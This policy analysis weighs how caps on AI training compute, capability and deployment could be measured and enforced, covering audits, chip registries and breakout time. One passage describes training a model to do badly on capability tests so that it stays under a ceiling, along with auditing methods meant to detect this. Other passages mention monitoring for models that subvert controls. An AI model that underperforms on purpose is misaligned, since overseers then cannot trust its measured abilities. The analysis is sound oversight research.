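The EU's AI Act uses a cumulative total, and its threshold equals 10 of these units. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, include in this total activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes). The model in the table therefore reaches at least 11 units and crosses the threshold. The American executive order that Trump revoked left out synthetic data, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, so the total under that order would have been 9. Regulators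 also overlook reward models, according to the article, although the EU's wording seems broad enough to include them.

The recitals don't mention failed runs. If failed runs don't count toward a cap, a company can call a run a failure and continue from its half-trained weights. If they do count, one bad run can use up most of an allowance, and developers will avoid unfamiliar designs, including safer ones. A training cap could sensibly exclude a failed run unless the next model starts from its weights. The company would still learn from the excluded run, but a cap on research compute would cover that.

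Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, is harder to handle. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's ability with 3% of the compute. If only the small model's own training counts, a company could use one large model that predates the cap to produce any number of strong small ones. But if the large model's training counts in full toward every model that learns from it, the same 40 units of compute would be counted ten times for ten small models, adding 400 units to the totals.

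The larger model may also belong to another developer. Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, learned partly from text that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote. By the six-operations rule, its pretraining on about 10 trillion tokens took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Epoch estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which would bring the total close to the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate from Epoch's database that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that buys text from such a model gets some of the benefit of that training without having to count its compute. Rented chips are less of a problem, because the law can count the compute used in a training run regardless of who owns the chips.

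Under MIRI's rule, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. A developer near the cap will therefore prefer 16-bit numbers, because they make each operation more exact, even though they take more chip time and electricity.

### Epoch's objections to counting FLOP

Epoch and DeepMind also object in their article that some operations add more to capability than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, which was probably its base. The extra training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch thinks the same compute would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining. Part of the gain, however, came from letting o1 reason for longer during the test.

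DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison, because the same model was tested at different stages of training. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A company with little of its training compute allowance left would use the rest for reinforcement learning.

If a regulator counted each post-training operation as, for example, ten pretraining operations, the right multiplier would change quickly. When the article appeared, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would go from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal amount in four to seven months. After that, it couldn't grow much faster than developers' total compute, and each additional operation might add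 less. The methods also interact, since reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. Epoch says researchers don't yet understand these relationships well enough to build a reliable combined measure.

Epoch's remaining objection is that a model can become more capable after training without adding to its training compute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes a Claude model a much better programmer by connecting it to tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also scored much higher with tools than without them.

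Like Heim and Koessler, the article suggests that governments keep using compute to choose which models deserve scrutiny. Epoch's own estimates of training compute include pretraining and post-training but leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. A cap based on those estimates but enforced using the EU's broader count would therefore be stricter than legislators intended.

### A fixed number applies to more models each year

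Even with a perfect count, a fixed limit affects more developers as large training runs become common. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed two well-known thresholds:

| Training compute above | Models by April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

One forecast of how many models will exceed a compute threshold begins with a projection of the total compute used for AI, then estimates the part that goes into training released models, and finally how developers divide that part among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, each tenfold range of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contained about the same number of models. When the largest training runs grow tenfold, another full range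 of models lies above a fixed threshold, so the number of new models that cross it rises every year.

As more models exceed a fixed threshold that triggers testing, regulators and developers have more work. A cap at the same level would forbid all those models, so a limit that stopped two models at first could stop dozens a few years later. Some supporters want this because better methods make a training run of fixed size more dangerous over time. But the cap's economic cost also rises, even if the law doesn't change.

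Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Like Hooker's moving threshold, it would suit a testing office with a fixed staff but wouldn't work as a cap.

The forecasts depend on a subjective weighting of two sources. One implied that total AI compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, the other by 6.3. Kumar and Manning gave the first three times the weight of the second and used about 4.1. Their data include only models that met a test of notability, such as wide use or high cost, so the count is probably too low, especially for models well below the frontier. But the count also includes some models that the EU's rules don't cover, such as those available only in China.

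### Compute, tokens and tasks

A deployment cap also needs a unit. Suppose a company replaces its model with one that needs half as many operations per token and two-thirds as many tokens per task. If compute is capped at the old level, the company can produce twice as many tokens and complete three times as many tasks. If tokens are capped instead, it can complete 1.5 times as many tasks. If tasks are capped, it can complete no more than before, but it needs only a third of the compute.

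Companies already charge by the token, so they have the records that a token cap would need. But the law would have to specify which tokens count. A coding agent sends the model a long history of its work with each new request, and the server caches the results of processing that history to avoid repeating the work. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from real programming sessions, in which the median request has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. In its sample session, the last request reads about 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390. That request would count as 390 tokens if the cap covered only output, about 2,000 if it also covered new input, and almost 237,000 if it covered cached input too.

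A limit on output tokens alone would encourage companies to put more work into the input, and a limit on all tokens would encourage them to shorten the agent's history, which might cause more mistakes. Neither limit accounts for model size. A token from a model with a trillion weights takes about 100 times as many operations as one from a model with 10 billion, so companies would have a reason to use their largest models.

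The length of the input also affects how much computing a token takes. Tests listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its research, found that the wait before GPT-5.6 Sol starts answering grows with the square of the input length, while the wait for Claude Opus 5 grows nearly in proportion to it. Doubling a long input would quadruple the wait for GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly double it for Claude Opus 5. Waiting time is only a rough guide to compute, but the difference suggests that a token cap would allow very different amounts of computing for the same number of tokens.

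Companies divide text into tokens differently, so Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* converts every model's speed into OpenAI tokens. A regulator that caps tokens could also convert them to a common unit. Otherwise, a company could redesign its tokens to hold more text and produce more text under the same cap.

The number of completed tasks is a closer measure of AI's effect on jobs, and perhaps of misuse, but tasks have no standard size. Fixing a spelling mistake and writing an accounting program could each count as one task. A company under a task cap would combine small requests into large ones. Artificial Analysis can calculate a cost per task because it gives every model the same questions, whereas customers' requests vary. A regulator could use a fixed set of tasks to estimate how much work a unit of compute can do, then use that estimate to adjust a compute cap, though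 the tasks would have to resemble real use.

A cap could also limit spending, which companies already record, but it would weaken quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for 25 to 100 times as much work of the original quality after two years. Some of the fall came from economic forces such as competition, so a spending cap could allow more work just because companies accepted lower profits.

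### More agents from the same FLOP/s

Limits on computing capacity have a similar problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, both figures compare all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2025. They measure what the chips could do, not how much people used them.

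Compute capacity here is the sum of the chips' peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Epoch used the same unit in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* to estimate the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Agentic capacity is based on Epoch's new Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. In the standard request, the model has 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones. To write each token, a chip has to fetch a lot of stored data, so its memory and its connections to other chips often limit it more than its arithmetic speed does.

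Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips explain most of the difference. They supply about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak compute, so a unit of peak compute on Blackwell chips can do about 2.7 times as much agentic work as a unit on the other chips (73/50 divided by 27/50). Owners could therefore replace old chips with Blackwell ones and run many more agents without exceeding a cap on total FLOP/s.

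Companies could also use the difference to get around an allocation floor. Suppose a company's chips match the world's mix and it must devote 70% of its peak compute to customers. It could assign customers all its older chips and two-fifths of its Blackwell chips. The Blackwell chips it kept would provide 30% of its peak compute but about 44% of its capacity to run agents. Requiring the same mix of chips for every use would prevent this.

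Better memory does less to weaken a cap on the operations chips perform than a cap on how fast they could calculate. It lets a chip finish the same request sooner, but the request takes about the same number of operations. The law should therefore distinguish between the two measures.

The 4.6 figure has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware but not about how well software uses the chips. When Epoch tested its estimate with Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate still holds, but if software for new chips is less mature than software for older ones, the real growth was lower. Epoch also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. The move from Nvidia's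 H200 to the GB300 increased capacity per chip eightfold, whereas Epoch expects the next generation to increase it only 2.2 times.

### The ECI as a legal limit

A limit on capability avoids these problems of hardware and accounting, but companies and officials would then argue about the test. To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI fits a curve of this form to each benchmark's results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (k − d)))

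Here k is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability score of 150 answers half the questions correctly, one at 160 gets 88%, one at 170 gets 98% and one at 180 gets 99.8%. Near the top, small errors in the test therefore produce large errors in the ability score. Judged on this benchmark alone, a model that gets 97% has an estimated ability of 167, and one that gets 99% has an estimated ability of 173. Two errors in the answer key of a 100-question test could account for the whole difference.

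A perfect score is a bigger problem, because the curve never reaches 100%. The statistician has to replace the score with a slightly lower one, which is called clipping. Using 99% gives the model an ability of 173, and using 99.9% gives 185. Epoch's method draws on many benchmarks, which should reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice still matters.

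According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so Epoch has to keep adding harder tests. Each time it adds results, it refits the whole system, and scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data. These shifts are harmless in research, but under a legal ceiling of 165, a model could go from 164.8 to 165.1 and become illegal without anyone changing it. The law could use a fixed edition of the index, but within a few years that edition would no longer distinguish between the best models.

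Epoch also changed its statistical method in November. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A regulator could use these estimates to require that the top of a model's uncertainty interval stay below the ceiling. Developers would then want more thorough testing, because additional results usually narrow the interval.

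A single score also hides unusual strengths. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. A company could therefore stay below a general ceiling and still build a system that excels at hacking. Epoch publishes a separate cybersecurity index that includes tests missing from the general one. For a ceiling on research models, AI Futures Project would emphasize risky skills, such as automating AI research, and keep some benchmarks private.

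High scores don't guarantee good work either. In November, Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. This suggests that an ECI ceiling meant to protect jobs might take effect too early. The result is much weaker evidence about hacking, where one success in many attempts can be enough.

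The index was designed for developers who want high scores. Epoch guards against selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting independent results. Under a ceiling, a developer would want a low score and could train its model to do badly on the relevant tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden skill, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training. The group doesn't report any tests of these methods. A company could also submit a model with weak tools and give it better ones later, so the ceiling would have to apply to the model with the best tools available.

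### Perplexity depends on the text

It is harder to score badly on purpose when the measure is perplexity and auditors watch the loss throughout pretraining. But the result depends on which text the auditors choose. Suppose model A has a log-perplexity of 0.5 on code and 1.5 on ordinary prose, and model B has 0.6 and 1.3. On a test that is nine-tenths code, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.67, so A looks more capable, since lower is better. On an equal mixture, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.95, so B looks more capable. Measuring loss per byte corrects for differences in how models split text into tokens, but auditors still have to choose the text.

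OpenAI tests models on its own code, so the scores mainly measure how well a model predicts that kind of code. A model trained on similar code will score better than an equally capable model that wasn't. A limit based on these scores would therefore give companies a reason to leave such code out of pretraining and train on it after the official measurement.

The average also barely reflects rare skills. If one test token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to make a dangerous virus, a model that goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 50% lowers its log-perplexity by ln 50 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0004. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 that Pachocki expects to bring new abilities is about 150 times as large. A company could add or remove the dangerous knowledge with almost no effect on the score, so a limit on perplexity can't replace tests for particular dangers.

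### How a scoring error changes a weighted total

Errors in a capability score matter most when the score multiplies compute. In the earlier example, where weights doubled with every five points, a company's weighted total was 85. Of that, 40 came from the 10 units of compute it spent on its strongest model, which scored 170. If the tester gives the strongest model a lower score, the totals change as follows:

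| Score given to the strongest model | Its weight | Weighted total | Compute on models above 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (correct) | 4 | 85 | 10 |
| 167 | 2.64 | 71.4 | 10 |
| 164 | 1.74 | 62.4 | 0 |

A three-point error reduces the strong model's weighted use by 34%, as much as hiding a third of the compute used for that model. Under a cap of 85, the company could then increase its use of the strong model from 10 units to 15, which would bring its total to 106 at the correct weight. With a six-point error, it could use 23 units, and the true total would be 137, 61% above the cap.

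The three-point error has no effect on the subset above 165, because the model still scores above the line. The six-point error removes the model from the subset, so the company could run it without limit even if the cap on that subset were zero. Officials could reduce this risk by testing models near the line more carefully, whereas with a weighted cap they need accurate scores for every strong model that a company uses heavily.

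Scores that are too high hurt the company. If the tester scores the strongest model at 173, its weight rises to 6.06, and the company has to cut the model's use from 10 units to 6.6. Companies would contest scores that are too high and accept ones that are too low, so the errors left uncorrected would tend to favor them.

Flatter weights would reduce the damage from scoring errors. If the weight doubled every ten points instead of every five, a three-point error would remove 19% of the strong model's weighted use instead of 34%. But that model would then count only twice as much as one that scored 160, instead of four times. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still holds, the steeper weights would count models roughly in proportion to the length of the tasks they can do. Nobody has shown that danger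 rises at the same rate, so officials would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a measure less sensitive to errors.

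## How compliance could be checked

A company may misreport what counts toward a cap, even if the law defines it carefully. Someone outside the company has to check the figures, and the evidence they need depends on whether the cap limits compute, capability or deployment.

| Cap on | What an inspector must see |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The number, type and location of the chips |
| Training compute | A complete record of the jobs the chips ran, and which model each job changed |
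| Research compute | The same record, with the purpose of each job |
| External deployment | Who sent the requests, who paid for them and which model answered |
| Capability | Every strong model, including unreleased ones, with its best tools and without its safeguards |

An inspector can compare a company's job records with what its chips could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s that average 40% of their peak speed for 30 days perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company's records account for only 8 × 10²⁴, the missing 2.4 × 10²⁴ is more than twice what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for one training run. But the company could reply that its chips averaged 31% of peak speed, which would explain the whole difference. The inspector therefore needs an independent measure of how much the chips were used, such as their power use.

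### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors who work inside a company could see most of this evidence without any new technology. AI Futures Project proposes that they check whether compute reported as serving customers is actually used for outside customers. The auditors could come from independent organizations that the government certifies, much as private bodies accredit colleges, or from a government agency.

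Anthropic has given outsiders the most access so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees there have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have one of two lower tiers of access, and those in the lowest need approval to publish.

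METR's access was designed for assessing risks, and its gaps would make a cap harder to check. Anthropic withholds model architecture, which probably includes the number of weights. Without that number, an auditor can't use the six-operations rule to check total training compute and has to work from chip records instead. Anthropic also withholds customer data, so METR may be unable to confirm that a supposed customer isn't a research contractor.

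OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. The pilots described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, are narrower than that commitment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the start-up Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

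OpenAI says it will give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and unreleased models (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Critics quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* object that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and can speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak with others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The pilots also don't cover how the company divides its compute, so they would be unlikely to reveal a breach of a research cap.

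OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay one of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that no one should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. A law imposing a cap could let the government assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

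Even with good access, a model's capability is hard to establish. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But the time-horizon result depended heavily on how METR identified and treated certain runs, and a company accused of exceeding a capability ceiling could dispute those choices. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

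Companies' own accounts of their research are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size and questions in a review published in May, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case about automated research.

### Employees who report a breach

AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce its compute floors if the penalties for cheating were harsh. A company can falsify its records, but the people who run its data centers would probably notice.

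If 50 employees know about a hidden project and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 23%. Whistleblowing could therefore become less reliable just as automated research becomes more dangerous, unless auditors can also read the agents' logs.

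California already protects employees who report AI activities they reasonably believe are illegal or create a catastrophic danger, according to the Institute for Progress. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen such protections. Under a numerical cap, an employee would only need to show that the company had exceeded it.

Employees also need to know what they may tell an auditor. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from talking. Under its pilot, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

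### Checking the chips and what they run

A chip registry would give inspectors a list to check. Under MIRI's draft, each government would report the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the registry until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't report working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. Governments could build much of the registry from sales records, so it would need little new technology.

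The register would not show what the chips are doing. Sensors on a data center's power and network lines could help distinguish training from serving customers, because the two produce different patterns. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly combine their updates to the same weights. When a company serves customers, small groups of chips answer separate requests and exchange much less data with the rest of the building.

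Training sends much more data between groups of chips than inference does, so inspectors could create data centers that permit only inference by replacing the fast connections between groups with slow ones. Suppose a developer is training a model with 500 billion weights and sends a 16-bit update for each weight. Each full set of updates is a terabyte of data and takes more than five minutes to send at 25 gigabits per second. A run that needed 100,000 sets would spend about a year sending them. Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so inspectors would have to keep checking that the restriction still worked. The restriction also wouldn't stop agents from doing AI research or generating training data, because both are inference.

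Other methods check a particular job:

- Inspectors can re-run part of a declared job and compare the results. If a disguised training run uses 5% of a data center's compute and inspectors re-run 60 equal pieces of work chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one piece of it. They must allow for small differences, since chips don't always round numbers in the same order.
- A secure area on a chip can sign a statement identifying the software it ran, which is called attestation. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the data, but has to trust that nobody has tampered with the chip.
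- A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computer performed a stated calculation, which reveals nothing else about the data. Producing one for a large model still takes far more computing than the original job.

The Institute for Progress considers none of these technologies mature and says barely 50 people worldwide work on them, by some optimistic measures. It proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about small data centers and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team cheated.

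Controls built into chips are also not ready yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand secret tampering by a capable government, and they saw little progress in the year after it appeared. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add controls to existing chips in one to two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

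All these methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about, so a valid proof of what one data center ran gives no information about another that the company never declared.

### Split companies and false customers

A company can gain from splitting up when a rule gives each firm a fixed allowance. Under Calero's cap of 100 units, two halves of one company could use 200 units between them. At the rates in the earlier example, dividing 100 units evenly between two firms would also cut the total owed under Calero's tax from the price of 58 units to the price of 6. Splitting gains nothing under an allocation floor, because 5% of each half adds up to 5% of the whole.

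Calero would count related firms together, but the law would need a test of when firms are related. A test based on ownership alone would be too narrow, since two firms with different shareholders can share staff, code and unpublished results. Under a training cap, the compute already used to train a model should still count after the model is sold, so that one firm can't train a model up to the limit and sell it to another for further training. MIRI's draft similarly forbids owners to divide clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid inspection.

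Relabelling research as customer use is harder to detect, because the same model on the same chips can do either. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and must use 70 for customers. To double its capability research from 5 units to 10, it could invent a fake customer that buys 5 units, but that customer would account for about 7% of sales. Auditors could examine the largest accounts first, check who owns them and follow the payments. The company could spread the work across hundreds of fake accounts, but it would then need to forge many more records and involve more people.

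AI Futures Project's proposed bans on training with customer data and buying AI-generated data would reduce the incentive to create such accounts. Auditors would have to enforce those bans too, for example by tracing the source of each large training dataset. If the law treats all compute as research until the company shows that an outside customer used it, missing records would count against the company.

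### Privacy and trade secrets

An auditor who checks customers' requests closely enough to catch relabelling may end up reading private conversations. Network monitors raise the same problem, but they could record only the volume and timing of traffic. Auditors could then ask for the contents only when the pattern looked suspicious, under rules that limited what they could copy or disclose.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because they may be the evidence an auditor needs. An auditor can't tell whether a job is training or research without learning something about how the company works. Anthropic's redaction rules are one compromise. Under a cap, an auditor could go further by publishing only whether the company complied and keeping the full records for a court.

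The Institute for Progress describes a more ambitious option, in which a trusted AI system inspects the sensitive records, reports only whether the company broke the agreement, and then has its memory erased. Both sides would have to trust the system, and it would have to resist records written to mislead it. Two rival governments might each suspect the other of having influenced the system's training.

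### One country or two rivals

A government can demand documents from its own companies, prosecute executives who lie and protect employees who report them. AI Futures Project therefore thinks that embedded auditors and government enforcement are enough to check domestic compliance. Attestation and cryptographic proofs would add assurance, and the group thinks a company is unlikely to tamper with hardware in its own data centers to defeat them.

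When rival states agree to limits, a government may organize the cheating it is supposed to punish. It can intercept chips before delivery, alter them in its own buildings and imprison whistleblowers. AI Futures Project therefore wants stronger hardware checks for an international agreement, such as devices that inspectors attach to network cables. It also expects the US and China to have trouble agreeing on auditors. If the two countries had to act without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than determining what it is computing.

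Under MIRI's draft, until the technology is ready, governments would accept continuous monitoring of every declared site by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors. If those methods couldn't show that the chips were complying, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues compare the monitoring with the two resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at each commercial nuclear plant, and with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1,400 surveillance cameras.

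Military and intelligence data centers are especially hard to check because no country wants foreign inspectors inside them. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. But a government planning to cheat would have good reason to do it at one of these sites, so weaker inspection there could undermine trust in the whole agreement.

### Undeclared compute and breakout time

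Breakout time is the interval between breaking a cap and benefiting from the violation. In arms control, the term usually means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb. Other countries must detect the violation, agree on a response and carry it out within the breakout time.

For a training cap, the first part of the interval is the length of the forbidden run. If H100 chips average 40% of their peak speed, the times are:

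| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A country that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month. The same site could complete three such runs between two 90-day updates of MIRI's register, so the register is useful only with continuous monitoring. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That would help them confirm a breach quickly, but governments might still need weeks to agree on a response.

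Undeclared chips could matter even if they are a small share of the total. In the AI 2040 scenario, the US and China miss about 1.5% of existing chips, or roughly 225,000 H100 equivalents on Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days if they were gathered in one place. But many would be scattered in small groups with slow connections, and a site large enough to hold them all would be hard to hide, so the greater danger is a few sites with thousands of chips each.

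The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to look for such sites using satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and records of chip deliveries. It thinks the agencies would have to do much of the checking if countries made an agreement before better technology was available.

Governments could also lengthen breakout time by scrapping their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, assuming that methods don't improve. They prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can track the hardware. If a cap were set just below a dangerous capability, breakout time would be short however few chips a country had, because a small advance would be enough to reach that capability.

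### What US law allows

Congress could probably enact any of these caps under its constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce. It is much more doubtful that a president could impose one alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, but concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits.

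The US executive branch has two main statutes to work with. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of chips, software and technical knowledge to other countries and to foreign nationals in the US. It does not clearly cover an American company that trains a model at home for its own use. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the government collect information from industry and direct scarce goods toward national defense. The Biden administration used the information-collection power to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but that power does not let the government forbid the runs. Restricting private research through the power to direct goods would be a novel reading of the law.

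Courts would probably be skeptical of a cap that Congress had not clearly authorized. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A numerical limit on an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year would almost certainly count as such a decision.

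Inspections also raise a question under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Officials who want a company's records usually need a warrant, or must first let the company object before a neutral judge. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Congress could provide for quick warrants, or require companies to accept inspections as a condition of a license to run large clusters.

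Scher and colleagues note that if the government took over chips to put them in monitored sites, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay fair compensation. It would have to pay less often for limiting how owners use their chips, though courts decide case by case. MIRI's proposed ban on publishing some research would also face a First Amendment challenge, because courts treat scientific papers, and often computer code, as speech.

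A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and binding private companies usually takes a further law. Congress passed such a law in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer.

### Which breaches are easiest to prove

With auditors inside the companies and the technology available in late 2026, the caps rank as follows, from the easiest breach to prove to the hardest:

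1. Computing capacity. Inspectors can count chips and compare the total with factory and sales records. They don't have to know what the chips are for, and a large undeclared site is itself proof of a breach. Small clusters are the weak point.
2. Training compute. A run far above the cap occupies many chips for days or weeks and leaves a model behind. A company just over the limit can argue about what counts, but it would struggle to explain away a run ten times too large.
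3. External deployment. Both the company and its customers have records of what they bought, so auditors can compare the two. They still have to identify false customers, and a company under a customer floor has a strong reason to invent them.
4. Research compute. Auditors have to judge the purpose of thousands of small jobs, many of which agents start without a person's involvement. The nine-month rule has the same difficulty, since a model's age is easy to check but its use in research is not. Counting all compute as research unless a customer demonstrably used it would make a breach almost as easy to prove as one of a customer floor.
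5. Capability. A company can hide a model, make it perform badly or challenge the test. Even honest tests can disagree, because scores depend on the model's tools and time.
6. Capability-weighted total. To prove a breach, an inspector needs reliable records of how much the company used each model and a defensible score for each one. The company can escape by casting doubt on either.
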